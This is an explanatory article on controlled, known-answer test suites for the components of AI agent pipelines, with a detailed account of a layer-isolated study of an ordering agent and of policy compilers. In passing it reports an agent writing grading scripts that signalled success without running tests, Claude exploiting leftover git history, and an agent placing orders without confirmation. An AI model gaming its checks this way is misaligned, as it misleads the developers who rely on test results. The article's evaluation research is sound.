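# Controlled test suites with known answers for the components of AI agent systems

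## What a controlled suite is and which components it tests

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by calling tools. It might look up an order, read the result, and then decide whether to send an email or look up something else. Many agents are pipelines of several parts. A controlled suite tests one part at a time, while an end-to-end benchmark scores only whether the whole system completed the task. The suite is a set of constructed test cases in which the tester fixes the conditions and knows the correct answer beforehand. That answer is called the ground truth. The program, record or set of labels that supplies it during scoring is the answer key, which software testers call an oracle.

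Controlled suites are mostly for engineers who need to find which part to repair, while end-to-end scores come closer to what a user experiences.

### A refund, part by part

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that an $80 kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop allows automatic refunds of up to $100 once the agent has verified the customer's identity. This example is adapted from an illustrative test in Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. That test checks for a resolved ticket and a processed refund at the end, and for an identity check, a refund of at most 100 and a confirmation message along the way. It grades the agent as a whole, whereas the example here divides the work among four components.

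The compiler turns the customer's message and the shop's policy into a plan that software can execute: check identity, find the order, refund $80, send the confirmation. When it makes a mistake, the plan typically runs but does the wrong thing, such as refunding the entire order when only the kettle broke. Structural checks don't catch this. The compiler in *Purpose IR* (2026) rejects plans with duplicate identifiers, circular dependencies or malformed arguments, but the paper acknowledges that a plan that passes these checks may not capture what the user meant. For a similar reason, the compiler in *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (2026) accepts a workflow only after simulating the original instructions and the compiled version on a range of hypothetical cases.

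A router receives a step of the plan and a list of workers, and chooses which worker should do the step. In the shop, the workers might be a payments agent, a shipping agent and a general-purpose model that costs more per call. The router makes an error whenever a better choice was on the list. For example, it might assign a refund to the shipping agent, which has no refund tool, or to the expensive model when the payments agent would have done just as well.

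The pipeline must then hand over the task, along with some authority to act. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes delegation as transferring authority and responsibility as well as dividing up work. The input is a task and the delegating agent's permissions. The output is a task and a grant, such as permission to refund one specific order, once, up to $80. Delegation is safe if the receiving agent can do the permitted work and nothing else. A grant covering every order in the shop is too wide, and one that expires before the payment system responds is too narrow. Excess permission is worse when nobody can undo the result. The paper classes financial trades and external emails as irreversible, and refunds plausibly are too.

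The last component is the verifier, which accepts or rejects a plan, an action or a finished result. It can err by accepting wrong work (a false accept) or rejecting correct work (a false reject). Much depends on what it inspects. A worker's closing message that a refund is on its way is only a claim, so the verifier should check whether the payments database contains the refund. Some verifiers inspect nothing. The developers of the K2-Horizon language models had an agent write test environments and the scripts that grade them. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that in early runs the agent often wrote a script that signalled success without running any real tests.

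### What a pass or a fail leaves out

Suppose the router mistakenly sends the refund to the shipping agent. The shipping agent returns an error, the pipeline tries again with the payments agent, and the customer gets the $80. An end-to-end benchmark records a pass. The score would stay the same even if the router made this mistake on every refund, as long as the retry kept working.

Rescues like this are common enough to worry about, at least among coding agents. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 successful runs of a coding agent on real software issues, using eight models. It classed 10.7% of the runs as "lucky passes", which reached a working fix through blind retries, missing checks or cycles of breaking and repairing the code. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models. These figures depend on the cut-off chosen for a quality score, and a messy run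 is not the same as a routing error. They are decent evidence that passing runs can hide bad process, but they don't show how often any particular component fails.

The same problem turns up when developers collect data on delegation. In one experiment in *K2-Horizon*, a parent agent could hand one bounded piece of work to a child agent, and the child's work then inherited its label from the parent's run: correct if the parent's final result passed. So a child that returned rubbish to a parent that redid the job would count as correct. (The developers are open about this, and describe the labels as judgments of the parent.)

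A failed run also misleads, because its score doesn't show which component failed. Suppose the plan is right, the payments agent gets the job with the right permission, and the refund goes through, but the verifier rejects it because it checks for the status "refunded" and the database has "processed". The benchmark records a fail, just as it would if the compiler had produced a wrong plan, even though every component except the verifier worked.

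Both people and models try to find the cause of a failure by reading the log, a task called failure attribution, but it is hard. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave twelve language models the transcripts of failed multi-agent runs and asked for the earliest step that caused the failure. The best model found the right step 52.4% of the time on transcripts averaging 9 steps, and the best result was 39.3% on transcripts averaging 29 steps. Naming only the responsible agent was easier, with best results of 66.7% on the shorter transcripts and 82.1% on the longer ones. Some of the difficulty may come from prompting more than from ability, since Zheng and colleagues could identify the faulty step from the internal activations of small models more reliably than those models could name it.

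It is also not entirely clear what "the step that caused it" means. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) looks for the decisive error, the step whose correction would have recovered the run. It distinguishes this error from mistakes that a later step repaired and from later symptoms of an earlier mistake. But several steps in one run can meet that definition, and the convention is to blame the earliest, so even someone who read the logs perfectly would sometimes be choosing a step by convention.

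Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering*, turn this into a general complaint about how the field measures coding agents. Their best evidence comes from the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate there ranged from 58.0% to 79.8% depending on the harness, the software that manages the model's prompts, tools and retries. The scores people attribute to a model therefore measure the whole system. But the leaderboard can't show which part of the harness made the difference, because the harnesses differ in many ways.

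Gorinova and colleagues also object that coding benchmarks provide no signal about individual components. An end-to-end run can take hours and yields very little information. When it fails, the engineer has to guess which part is faulty or run more experiments to find it. Software engineers have long used both unit tests, which check one piece, and integration tests, which check the pieces together, and Gorinova and colleagues want the same for agents. They agree that end-to-end scores reflect real use, but object to relying on them alone. To the objection that testing every component takes too many resources, they reply that misattributing improvements wastes more, and that even one component-level metric helps. The point about a single metric seems right. The comparison of resources is plausible, but they give no figures for it.

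Researchers tested language systems piece by piece before there were agents, but the pieces were skills rather than components. In *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) built twenty toy tasks, usually called bAbI, from a small simulated world in which characters walk between rooms and pick things up. The simulation tracked where everything was, so it could produce a story, a question ("Where is the football?") and the right answer together. Each task tested one skill, such as counting or chaining two facts, as independently of the others as possible. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied the approach to commercial products with a method called CheckList. It combines simple cases with known labels (minimum functionality tests), edits that should leave the output unchanged, such as swapping one city for another (invariance tests),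 and edits that should push the output in a known direction (directional expectation tests). One commercial sentiment analyser failed 76.4% of the simple cases on negation. Agent pipelines have components, but CheckList treats a language model as a black box, partly because, as Ribeiro and colleagues observed, developers rarely built language models one component at a time.

### Knowing the answer beforehand

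A controlled suite depends on its answer key. Keys can be wrong, which is a separate subject. Testers can create a key without labelling every case by hand, as described next.

One way to get known answers is to generate each task together with its solution, as bAbI does. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) takes this approach for small language models that call tools. Its suite, EffectWorld, simulates an office with a calendar, a mailbox, contacts and a task list. For each task, a generator produces a request in English, a starting state, conditions that must hold at the end, and two plans that reach the goal. One plan is optimal, and the other makes unnecessary calls, such as re-reading data after writing it or looking up something the user already said. On the test split of 498 tasks, the wasteful plans average 4.52 calls and the optimal ones 2.11.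 Because the optimal count is known, a tester can see whether an agent that succeeded used more calls than it needed, which a pass rate doesn't show. To check the answer key, a separate program removed unnecessary calls from the wasteful plans, and this reduced every one to exactly the optimal number.

EffectWorld scores an agent with a program, without a human or model judge. The program reruns the agent's calls on a fresh copy of the starting state and inspects the result. The agent succeeds if the goal conditions hold, its final answer contains the required facts, nothing outside the goal changed, and no call broke a safety rule. The safety rules depend on each tool's declared effects. Issuing a refund, like sending an email, counts as "destructive" because it can't be undone, so the agent must propose the refund and wait for the customer to confirm.

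The suite also has an online shop that handles refunds, and the shop's tools never appear in the training data. Kovalenko and Redchych trained one version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with extra examples of declining requests that none of the offered tools could serve. It completed 73.9% of the shop tasks, against 74.4% for the original model, a difference well within the noise. But the trained model paid, cancelled or refunded without a confirmed proposal 64 times, compared with 7 for the original. It also succeeded on only 5% of refunds for delivered orders, compared with 86% for a model given the same training without the extra examples.

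EffectWorld tests a single tool-calling agent, so in the refund pipeline it would cover the worker but not the router. Its tasks are short and its requests come from templates. Its simulated customer approves every proposal it recognises, even one to act on the wrong thing, and the replay then counts the action as properly confirmed.

A tester can also start from a correct case and introduce a known error, which engineers call fault injection. For example, the tester can change $80 to $800 in the record of a correct refund and give it to the verifier, which should reject it. The tester knows exactly where the fault is. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) applies this method to software that checks records of which agent delegated what to whom. The software rejected all 27,000 altered records and accepted all the valid chains in 1,000 ordinary runs.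 The second result matters because a checker that rejects everything would also reject every altered record. The rejections are evidence only about the five kinds of alteration tested. Anthropic more generally advises testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it shouldn't.

Whether a router made the right choice depends on how the other choices would have turned out, so the tester can send every request to every worker and record the results and costs in a table. Scoring a router then only requires looking up its choices. Building the table gets expensive, since 200 requests and 5 workers take 1,000 runs. The table is also noisy, because a language model can succeed on one run and fail on the next. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time. With one run per worker on each request,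 the table could easily show the wrong worker as best.

Some routing rules need no test cases. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (2026) describes a compiler that can prove, for all possible inputs, that a request reaches exactly one branch of a decision tree. If the branch depends on a trained classifier, such as one that detects attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, the proof does not show that the classifier is right, so testers still need to check it on cases with known answers.

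### Isolation and ablation

Testing a component in isolation means giving it fixed inputs and scoring its outputs. For example, a tester gives a verifier 200 recorded refunds, half of them wrong, and counts the false accepts and false rejects without running the rest of the pipeline. In an ablation, the tester removes the verifier or replaces it with something trivial, then reruns the whole pipeline to see how the overall result changes.

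Testing a component in isolation measures how well it does its job, while ablation measures how much the system currently depends on it, so the two results can disagree. A verifier that misses half of all bad refunds scores poorly in isolation, but removing it changes very little if the payments agent almost never issues a bad refund. Similarly, a router can choose perfectly between two workers, yet removing it has little effect if both workers are equally good.

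Ablation also takes more resources than the other method, and developers often skip it. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) describes PAWNI, a pipeline of eight agents that helps people write prompts. Each agent works from the previous one's output, so the developers couldn't trace any result that users saw to a particular agent. Their logs gave some evidence about three of the eight. But they ran no ablations, so they don't know how the final prompt would have changed without the agent that gathers background knowledge, or with one judge instead of four, and they limit their claims to the pipeline as a whole. Ablations might not have settled everything either, because a large failure in one component sometimes produces only a small change in the overall score. *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) demonstrated this effect, called masking, on an ordering agent.

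Testing a component in isolation works best when the component behaves the same way every time. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends ordinary unit tests for tools, memory and knowledge bases, but finds them much less informative for the language model, whose output varies. A tester can still hold the model's inputs fixed, for instance by supplying recorded tool results, as *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) proposes. The same paper warns that such tests can't establish how every agent built on the model will behave.

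Some faults don't belong to any single component, which is why *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends keeping end-to-end tests alongside component tests. Suppose the compiler starts writing "reimburse" in its plans where it used to write "refund". The plans are still correct, so the compiler passes its suite. The router also passes, because its suite consists of old plans that all contain "refund". But when the shop runs, the router has no rule for "reimburse" and sends the customer with the broken kettle to the shipping agent.

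## An ordering agent tested layer by layer

*Layer-Isolated Evaluation* tests a commercial ordering agent that customers write to in ordinary language over several messages. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart, answers questions about the food, and places the order once the customer explicitly confirms it. A language model holds the conversation, but much of the work around it is done by ordinary code that always gives the same output for the same input. Zhang and colleagues wrote a controlled test suite for that code, then broke the code in seven places, one at a time, and recorded which test cases failed.

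### The layers and their test cases

The study calls the agent's components layers. A customer at a kopitiam, a traditional Singaporean coffee shop, might ask for a "kopi-o kosong" (black coffee without sugar) and some toast. A reformulator can use a dictionary to rewrite unusual wording. The ontology layer matches the words to products on the menu using an ontology, here a structured catalogue of products and their names. A decomposer splits the message into sub-goals, one for the coffee and one for the toast. Other layers detect signals of the customer's intent, use fixed rules to decide whether to escalate the request, check for allergens and recalculate the price. A gate turns away requests outside the agent's scope, and a defence layer scans messages and blocks some of them.

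The suite has 238 test cases in 23 slices, with one or more slices for each layer. The largest slice has 43 cases, which check whether the agent labels the type of message correctly. The smallest non-empty slice has one case.

A typical case feeds fixed inputs to one layer's code and compares the output with an expected value, without calling the language model. For example, a pricing case supplies a cart and the restaurant's price list, then checks that the code computes the right total in cents and rejects the right products. Of the 238 cases, 225 run this way and take 2.39 seconds in total. The other 13 are older end-to-end cases that run separately.

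That is fast enough to test every proposed change to the code. Live testing is much slower. One conversation with the real agent takes 73 seconds at the median, and a single conversation proves little when the model's output varies. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) calculated that detecting a 10-point drop in a success rate takes about 100 live runs per scenario, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop. Fifty scenarios would need 5,000 runs, or about four days of back-to-back conversations with the ordering agent. Testers can shorten the wait by running conversations in parallel or by stopping once the evidence is clear, which cut the number of runs per check from 100 to about 22 in Bhardwaj's experiments.

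### A baseline for every slice

The suite has a stored baseline that records how many cases each slice contains, what share passed, and which failed. In the version Zhang and colleagues describe, the pass rate is 100% for every slice that contains cases. When a developer proposes a change, the software reruns the suite and blocks the change if any slice's pass rate falls below its baseline.

A pass therefore means that the tested behaviour hasn't changed, not that it is correct. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and call the suite a "drift detector". If the agent had always matched "kopi-o kosong" to a sweetened coffee, and a developer had recorded that as the expected answer, the suite would pass the mistake every day. It would also block a fix until someone corrected the answer key.

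When a slice has no cases, the software records its pass rate as null and labels it uncovered, because zero failures out of zero cases could otherwise easily appear as 100%. Four of the 23 slices are uncovered. Three concern memory and personalisation, and the fourth, routing, should check whether the agent picks the right tool. Zhang and colleagues list routing among the behaviours that a suite can test without a model, but their suite has no routing case.

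The null rule also makes it harder to improve a score by deleting tests. If someone breaks the out-of-scope gate and deletes all 11 of its cases, the slice becomes uncovered, which the software treats as a failure. But Zhang and colleagues overstate the rule when they write that removing tests can never raise the headline figure. The simplified code in the paper compares only pass rates, so a developer could delete just the failing cases and bring the slice back to 100%. Comparing the number of cases, which the baseline already stores, would detect these deletions.

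A single case is also enough to replace a null with a score. The software flags two slices as too small, one with one case and the other with three, but it still shows both at 100%.

### Seven faults, one at a time

To test whether the slices locate faults, Zhang and colleagues degraded seven layers one at a time, replacing the layer's entry point and rerunning the whole suite. For example, the degraded escalation rule never escalated, and the degraded defence scan let everything through. A script checked that each replacement had some effect. They did not change the safety validation code, the pricing code or the model's prompts.

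The table gives the results, with drops in percentage points. The failure counts follow from the percentages and slice sizes in the paper.

| Fault | Failures in the layer's own slice | Drop in that slice | Failures in other slices | Drop in the aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope gate never rejects | 4 of 11 | 36.4 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Intent signals always empty | 5 of 20 | 25.0 | 5 | 4.2 |
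| Escalation rule never escalates | 8 of 16 | 50.0 | 3 | 4.6 |
| Defence scan allows everything | 12 of 19 | 63.2 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Reformulator changes nothing | 12 of 15 | 80.0 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Decomposer finds no sub-goals | 10 of 11 | 90.9 | 4 | 5.9 |
| Ontology recognises nothing | 20 of 21 | 95.2 | 43 | 26.5 |

Six of the faults lowered the aggregate pass rate by 1.7 to 5.9 points and the pass rate on the matching slice by 25 to 91 points. (The paper's conclusion gives the aggregate range as 3 to 8 points, which doesn't match its own results.) The ontology fault lowered the aggregate by 26.5 points and caused failures in nine slices, because many other layers use the ontology's output.

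Zhang and colleagues call it "close to tautological" that a slice fails when its own layer breaks, since its cases were written to check that layer. But they could not have known in advance how few failures would occur in other slices. Excluding the ontology fault, 51 of the 65 failures were in the broken layer's own slice, and two of the six faults caused no failures in any other slice. If only the defence slice failed, an engineer would have a good idea where to look.

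Zhang and colleagues also ranked the 19 slices that have cases by how far each one fell. The broken layer's slice fell furthest in five of the seven experiments and second furthest in the other two. The ranking uses percentages, though, so a small slice can rank high after losing only a few cases. When the intent layer broke, the product knowledge slice lost 5 of its 6 cases and the intent slice lost 5 of its 20, so an engineer who started with the worst slice would have wrongly looked at product knowledge first.

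The paper explains the two exceptions by calling ontology and intent foundational layers, whose faults spread widely. This explanation fits the ontology layer well but the intent layer less well, since the intent fault touched two slices, the same number as the escalation fault. The paper's results table also lists intent among the local faults.

### Why the aggregate barely moves

The aggregate is the share of all 238 cases that pass, so each slice counts in proportion to its size. When one layer breaks:

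drop in the aggregate = (cases in the slice ÷ cases in the suite) × drop in the slice + spillover

Spillover is the number of failures in other slices divided by the number of cases in the suite. The broken out-of-scope gate had none. Its slice makes up 11/238 of the suite, and the fault made 4/11 of those cases fail, so the aggregate fell by 11/238 × 4/11 = 4/238, or 1.68 points. For the defence scan, the calculation is 19/238 × 12/19 = 12/238, or 5.04 points. The intent fault did have spillover. Five failures in its own slice lowered the aggregate by 2.1 points, and five in the knowledge slice lowered it by another 2.1.

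By the same formula, without spillover, the out-of-scope slice can lower the aggregate by at most 11/238, or 4.6 points, even if all 11 of its cases fail. If the developers wrote another 238 cases for other layers, the same broken gate would lower the aggregate by only 0.84 points.

Most of the masking that Zhang and colleagues describe as a discovery is arithmetic. Anyone who knew the slice sizes could have calculated the ceiling for each layer before running anything. The experiment was needed to measure the spillover, which happened to be small for six of the seven faults.

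People would also probably notice these drops in this suite, although Zhang and colleagues argue that a fall of a few points is easy to dismiss as noise. The suite has no noise. It normally passes 238 out of 238, so a result of 234 means something changed. A rule that blocked any fall in the aggregate would have stopped all seven faults. The slices make a fault easier to find once someone knows there is one.

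The argument is stronger for live benchmarks, whose scores are noisy. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setup. Computing resources also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench between the tightest and loosest resource settings, with the same model and tasks. A real drop of 1.7 points would be very hard to detect in a single run of either benchmark.

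Nobody measured how far the seven faults would lower the ordering agent's live success rate. The study's aggregate is the suite's own pass rate, weighted by how many cases the developers wrote for each layer. In live use, the weights would depend on what customers ask for. If a third of customers used wording that only the reformulator could handle, breaking it might lower the success rate by far more than 5.9 points. The model might also make up for a broken layer, for instance by asking customers which coffee they meant, which would reduce the drop. The study therefore shows that a pass rate averaged over many slices can hide a broken layer, but not that this agent's live success rate would hide one.

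### Leftover orders and a second restaurant

An early version of the experiment produced failures that the faults did not cause. Zhang and colleagues had reused one running copy of the agent's software for every pass through the suite. One test case places an order, and that order was still in the system when the next pass began, so cases that list a customer's orders failed. Because this happened under all seven faults, it looked as if every layer shared some dependency with the order-reading code.

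They found the mistake by running the suite twice with no fault and seeing that the results for some slices still changed. They fixed it by starting a fresh copy of the software for each pass. Without that check, they would have reported spillover that didn't exist, and spillover was the only part of the result that the test's design didn't determine in advance.

Leftover state can raise scores as well as lower them. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking through the git history (the record of code changes) left by earlier attempts.

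These tests all used one restaurant's menu, so Zhang and colleagues tested the same seven faults on a second menu, from Starbucks in Singapore, using 16 new cases. Scores on the matching slices fell by 50 to 100 points. For six of the seven faults, no other slice's score changed.

This adds less evidence than it seems to. Zhang and colleagues had checked beforehand that the new cases failed under the matching fault, so the large drops were certain. The absence of spillover isn't strong evidence either, because the 16 cases cover only the seven layers under test. On the first menu, the intent fault spilled into the knowledge slice, but the Starbucks set has no knowledge cases, so that spillover couldn't have appeared there.

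The second menu illustrates the masking formula. With only 16 cases, each failure lowers the aggregate by 6.25 points, and the aggregate fell by 6 to 38 points instead of 2 to 26. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the replication doesn't show how much masking a full-sized Starbucks suite would have.

### Faults that developers really made

The authors chose the seven faults, and each one disables a layer completely. Accidental faults are often narrower. The paper describes three accidental faults from the agent's history, and the suite as it stood would not have caught any of them.

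The most serious problem involved the confirmation gate, which stops the agent from placing an order before the customer says "confirm". The agent had sometimes placed orders without confirmation, so developers tightened the gate, but they made it too strict. For a period, in roughly half of conversations, the agent didn't place the order even after the customer explicitly confirmed. The overall score from a language model that automatically judged conversations barely changed, and people found the problem only by reading transcripts.

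The missing test belonged in the routing slice, which still had no cases when the paper came out. Zhang and colleagues argue that the null score at least identifies the risk. It does so only vaguely, since it shows that routing is untested but doesn't point developers to the confirmation gate.

They also suggest that the judge's flat score is a real-world case of masking, but their companion paper on the same agent, *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), points to a different cause. In 100 simulated conversations, a human reviewer confirmed 23 defects, but the automated check passed all 100. Across a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of those notes described problems with confirmation or the cart. Its scoring sheet had no category for such problems, so the judge filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The scoring sheet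 had no effect on the pass-or-fail verdict anyway, because a conversation failed only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule.

Here the judge's observations had no effect on the verdict, so someone needed to connect the judge's scores to it. Splitting the verdict into slices would not have helped, because this was not masking, in which a failure counts towards the average but has little weight.

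Developers had already fixed the other two faults, so Zhang and colleagues restored the old code from the version history and reran the suite. One fault had made the out-of-scope gate wrongly turn away questions about what the agent could do. The other had kept the agent from following a customer's reference to an option it had offered earlier. Neither fault changed the results on any slice.

Zhang and colleagues say the suite is behaving as it should, because it reports nothing about what it doesn't test and so avoids a false pass. That is hard to accept for the out-of-scope gate, whose slice had 11 cases and showed 100%, not null, despite a known bug in the code. The earlier experiment may help explain why. Only 4 of the 11 cases failed when the gate stopped rejecting anything, so the other seven are presumably requests that the gate should let through. Evidently none of them asks what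 the agent can do.

They conclude that they can't yet claim the slices locate real regressions. In the other real cases they could have replayed, someone had written the slice together with the fix, so it was bound to fail on the old code. They rightly want to test the slices on faults that developers discover after the slices are frozen.

### Finer coverage, and the model's share of the work

One remedy is to track coverage in units smaller than a layer, as Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) did in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* for ten workflows in which several agents hand work to each other. They automatically made 1,084 faulty versions of the workflows using fourteen kinds of small change, such as deleting a handoff or lifting a ban on a tool. Then they ran test suites on the original and faulty versions with real agents.

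A suite with a test for every agent, permission, ban and handoff detected all the faults covered by each detection criterion. A smaller suite, meant to resemble a developer's quick checks, detected 71.7% when the criterion was changes in tool use and handoffs, and 55.9% when it was only forbidden tool calls. The three smaller suites did worst on deleted bans, detecting between 19% and 28% of them. The full suite's perfect score is again partly a result of the test design, because most of the faults alter the elements it tests. The low scores are more informative because they show how much a suite can miss when it tests only some of those elements.

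Finer coverage won't help with faults that appear only when the code and the model interact. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 35 consecutive releases of Qwen Code, the software around a coding agent, on 50 tasks with the same model. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls but didn't solve significantly more tasks. Every example of degradation they documented had passed the project's automated checks. Those checks weren't organised by layer, so the study doesn't directly test the ordering agent's method. But a change can lead the model to make twice as many tool calls while all the surrounding code still works as specified. Zhang and colleagues likewise leave free-form conversation to live tests.

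Developers can test a fix for an incident like the confirmation failure by rerunning only part of the agent. *Chronicle* (2026), a tool for testing agents, records a failed run and replays it with new code in chosen places, taking everything else from the recording. A developer could replay a conversation in which the customer confirmed, reuse the model's recorded replies, and check that the repaired gate places the order. In a benchmark of six recorded failures, *Chronicle* reproduced each run identically 20 times without calling a model, and its tests flagged every incident that lacked a fix. The benchmark is small, but its tests are based on failures in recorded runs rather than faults the tester invented.

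Developers can also write the model's replies themselves. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* describes a scripted stand-in for the model that returns these prepared replies, so a tester can steer a conversation to the point they want to test. For the ordering agent, the script could call the ordering tool right after the customer confirms, and the test would check that the gate lets the call through. Finding out whether the real model makes that call still takes live runs.

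## Compilers that turn instructions into rules and workflows

The ordering agent's developers wrote its rules in code by hand. A compiler produces such rules from ordinary language, so a tester has to check separately whether the compiler captured what the instructions meant and whether the software executes or enforces the result correctly.

### The wrong rule, perfectly enforced

Suppose a hospital's policy lets billing clerks see a patient's medical identifier, but the compiler turns this into a rule that lets them see the patient's whole record. The access-control software will enforce the rule correctly and give clerks access to records they shouldn't see. The rule looks valid because it names a real group of users, a real action and a real resource. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) report that structural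 checks caught only 11 of 120 planted errors of this kind.

Habib and colleagues' own compiler, NGAC-IR, uses a language model to fill in a template for each sentence of a policy, recording who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition. Ordinary code then turns the templates into access rules. They tested it on 714 sentences from public requirements documents, and every output compiled. The researchers, with help from a language model, judged 95.7% of the outputs faithful to their sentences. The access-control software then gave the expected answer to all 390 test requests, but Habib and colleagues had worked out those answers from the compiled rules. If a rule had wrongly let a clerk read a whole record, the test would have counted that access as correct. They acknowledge this limitation and measure faithfulness separately because of it.

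Forcing the model to stay inside the template raised the compilation rate of its outputs from 95.5% to 100%, but the share that exactly matched the reference rules rose only from 44.1% to 44.5%.

Correctly translated rules can also lose meaning when they are exported. The access-control software can't check conditions, such as whether course registration has closed, so the first version of the exported rules granted 98 of 715 permissions at all times. A stricter version leaves those permissions out and passes them to the application to check.

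The gap between form and meaning can be much wider than this. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) reports on an agent that translates mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Of the agent's translations, 87.2% compiled, but only 57.7% passed an evaluation of their meaning. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues point out in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) that software that checks an agent's plan against a wrong formula can report no violation when the plan is unsafe.

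### CaMeLoT: from a request to temporal logic

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's plan before any tool runs. The agent writes its plan as a short program. CaMeLoT converts the program into a map of the possible orders of its steps, and a model checker searches the map for any path that breaks a rule.

The rules are in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with ideas such as "always", "eventually" and "until". One rule requires a security team's agent to eventually resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. Because plans can branch, the logic also distinguishes what must happen on every path from what must be possible on at least one.

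Fixed security rules don't cover what a particular user wants. Nikolaou and colleagues ran 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents, with fixed rules only. In 22 of them, both CaMeLoT and CaMeL, the system it extends, permitted a plan that didn't do what the user had asked. So CaMeLoT can also compile extra rules from the user's request. The model fills in one of ten typed obligations, such as "this tool only after that one" or "no side effects except these". Trusted code, rather than the model, then confirms that the tools exist and writes the logical formula.

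The translation test used the same 97 tasks. For each task, the answer key was the steps in the known solution that change something, such as sending a message. A translation was "exact" if it required the same set of tools, and "faithful" if it was exact or differed only by correctly marking a step as conditional.

| Domain | Tasks | Exact | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 16 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
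| Slack (workplace chat) | 21 | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Travel | 20 | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| All | 97 | 87.6% | 90.7% |

Every obligation in every domain was well formed and referred to real tools, even in banking, where the translations of 4 of the 16 tasks required the wrong set of tools. The test is also fairly lenient because it scores only which tools a translation requires, so one with the right tools in the wrong order would still count as exact.

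A faithful translation can still omit the condition in a user's request, as one of the paper's examples shows. The user asks the agent to check recent transactions and change the password if anything looks suspicious. The compiled formula requires that changing the password remains possible after the agent checks the transactions. A plan that changes the password regardless of what the transactions show would satisfy that formula. So would a plan that changes it only when nothing looks suspicious, because CaMeLoT's map records that the plan branches but not the condition for branching.

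A separate test of enforcement used 20 controlled cases, 12 based on AgentDojo and 8 on a security team's workflow. For each case, CaMeLoT compiled a formula from the text and applied it to two handwritten plans, one correct and one with a violation. It blocked all 20 plans with violations and passed all 20 correct plans.

Each compiled formula in this test was also equivalent to one that the researchers had written by hand, so the result shows that enforcement works when the translation is right, but not what happens when it is wrong. The sample is also small. Even if the cases were chosen at random, 20 out of 20 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. Nobody ran the rules compiled from all 97 requests against good and bad plans, so multiplying the two scores would not give a valid overall success rate.

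Nikolaou and colleagues also asked four models to write the logic directly, and counted the tasks for which every formula was valid and used only real names. GPT-4.1 nano succeeded on 12 of 97 tasks, GPT-4.1 mini on 79, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 96. With typed obligations, Haiku succeeded on all 97.

The paper presents this as evidence that the typed design is necessary. It is good evidence for the weakest model, but Haiku made only one invalid formula out of 494 when writing them directly. The comparison also measures only form. Haiku produced just 182 formulas through typed obligations, and the paper doesn't say whether the extra ones it wrote directly captured real requirements or were clutter. A better argument for the typed design is that trusted code writes valid formulas whichever model fills in the obligations.

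### COVENANT: from a document to a graph

CaMeLoT compiles rules for judging a plan, while *COVENANT* (Wang, Zheng and Wei, 2026) compiles the procedure itself from documents such as an airline's service policy.

COVENANT uses two intermediate representations. The first is a tree, called the workflow abstract syntax tree. To build it, a language model labels each piece of the document and extracts the actions and conditions, and ordinary code arranges them into sequences and branches. For the broken kettle, the tree would contain an identity check followed by a branch, with a refund on one side and a refusal on the other. COVENANT then converts the tree into a workflow control-flow graph, in which the branch becomes a decision point with two paths that rejoin before the closing message. When the agent runs, a controller shows it one point of the graph at a time and checks the result before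 moving on.

Wang, Zheng and Wei prove that converting the tree to a graph neither adds nor loses paths. So if the tree permits only what the document permits, the graph does too. They have no such proof for the tree, and they state that translation from natural language has no soundness guarantee. An automatic audit accepted all 120 generated graphs and rejected all 600 deliberately corrupted ones, but it checks only structure, and structural checks did very badly on the errors of meaning in the hospital example.

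A conventional compiler can have such a guarantee because its source language has a formal definition. Instructions in English depend on context and common sense, as *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* explains. Besides using simulated cases, the compiler in that paper checks the translation in small pieces. These checks don't prove that the whole translation is correct, but they seem to help a lot, since a version without them did 16 percentage points worse.

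#### Two pressures on the agent

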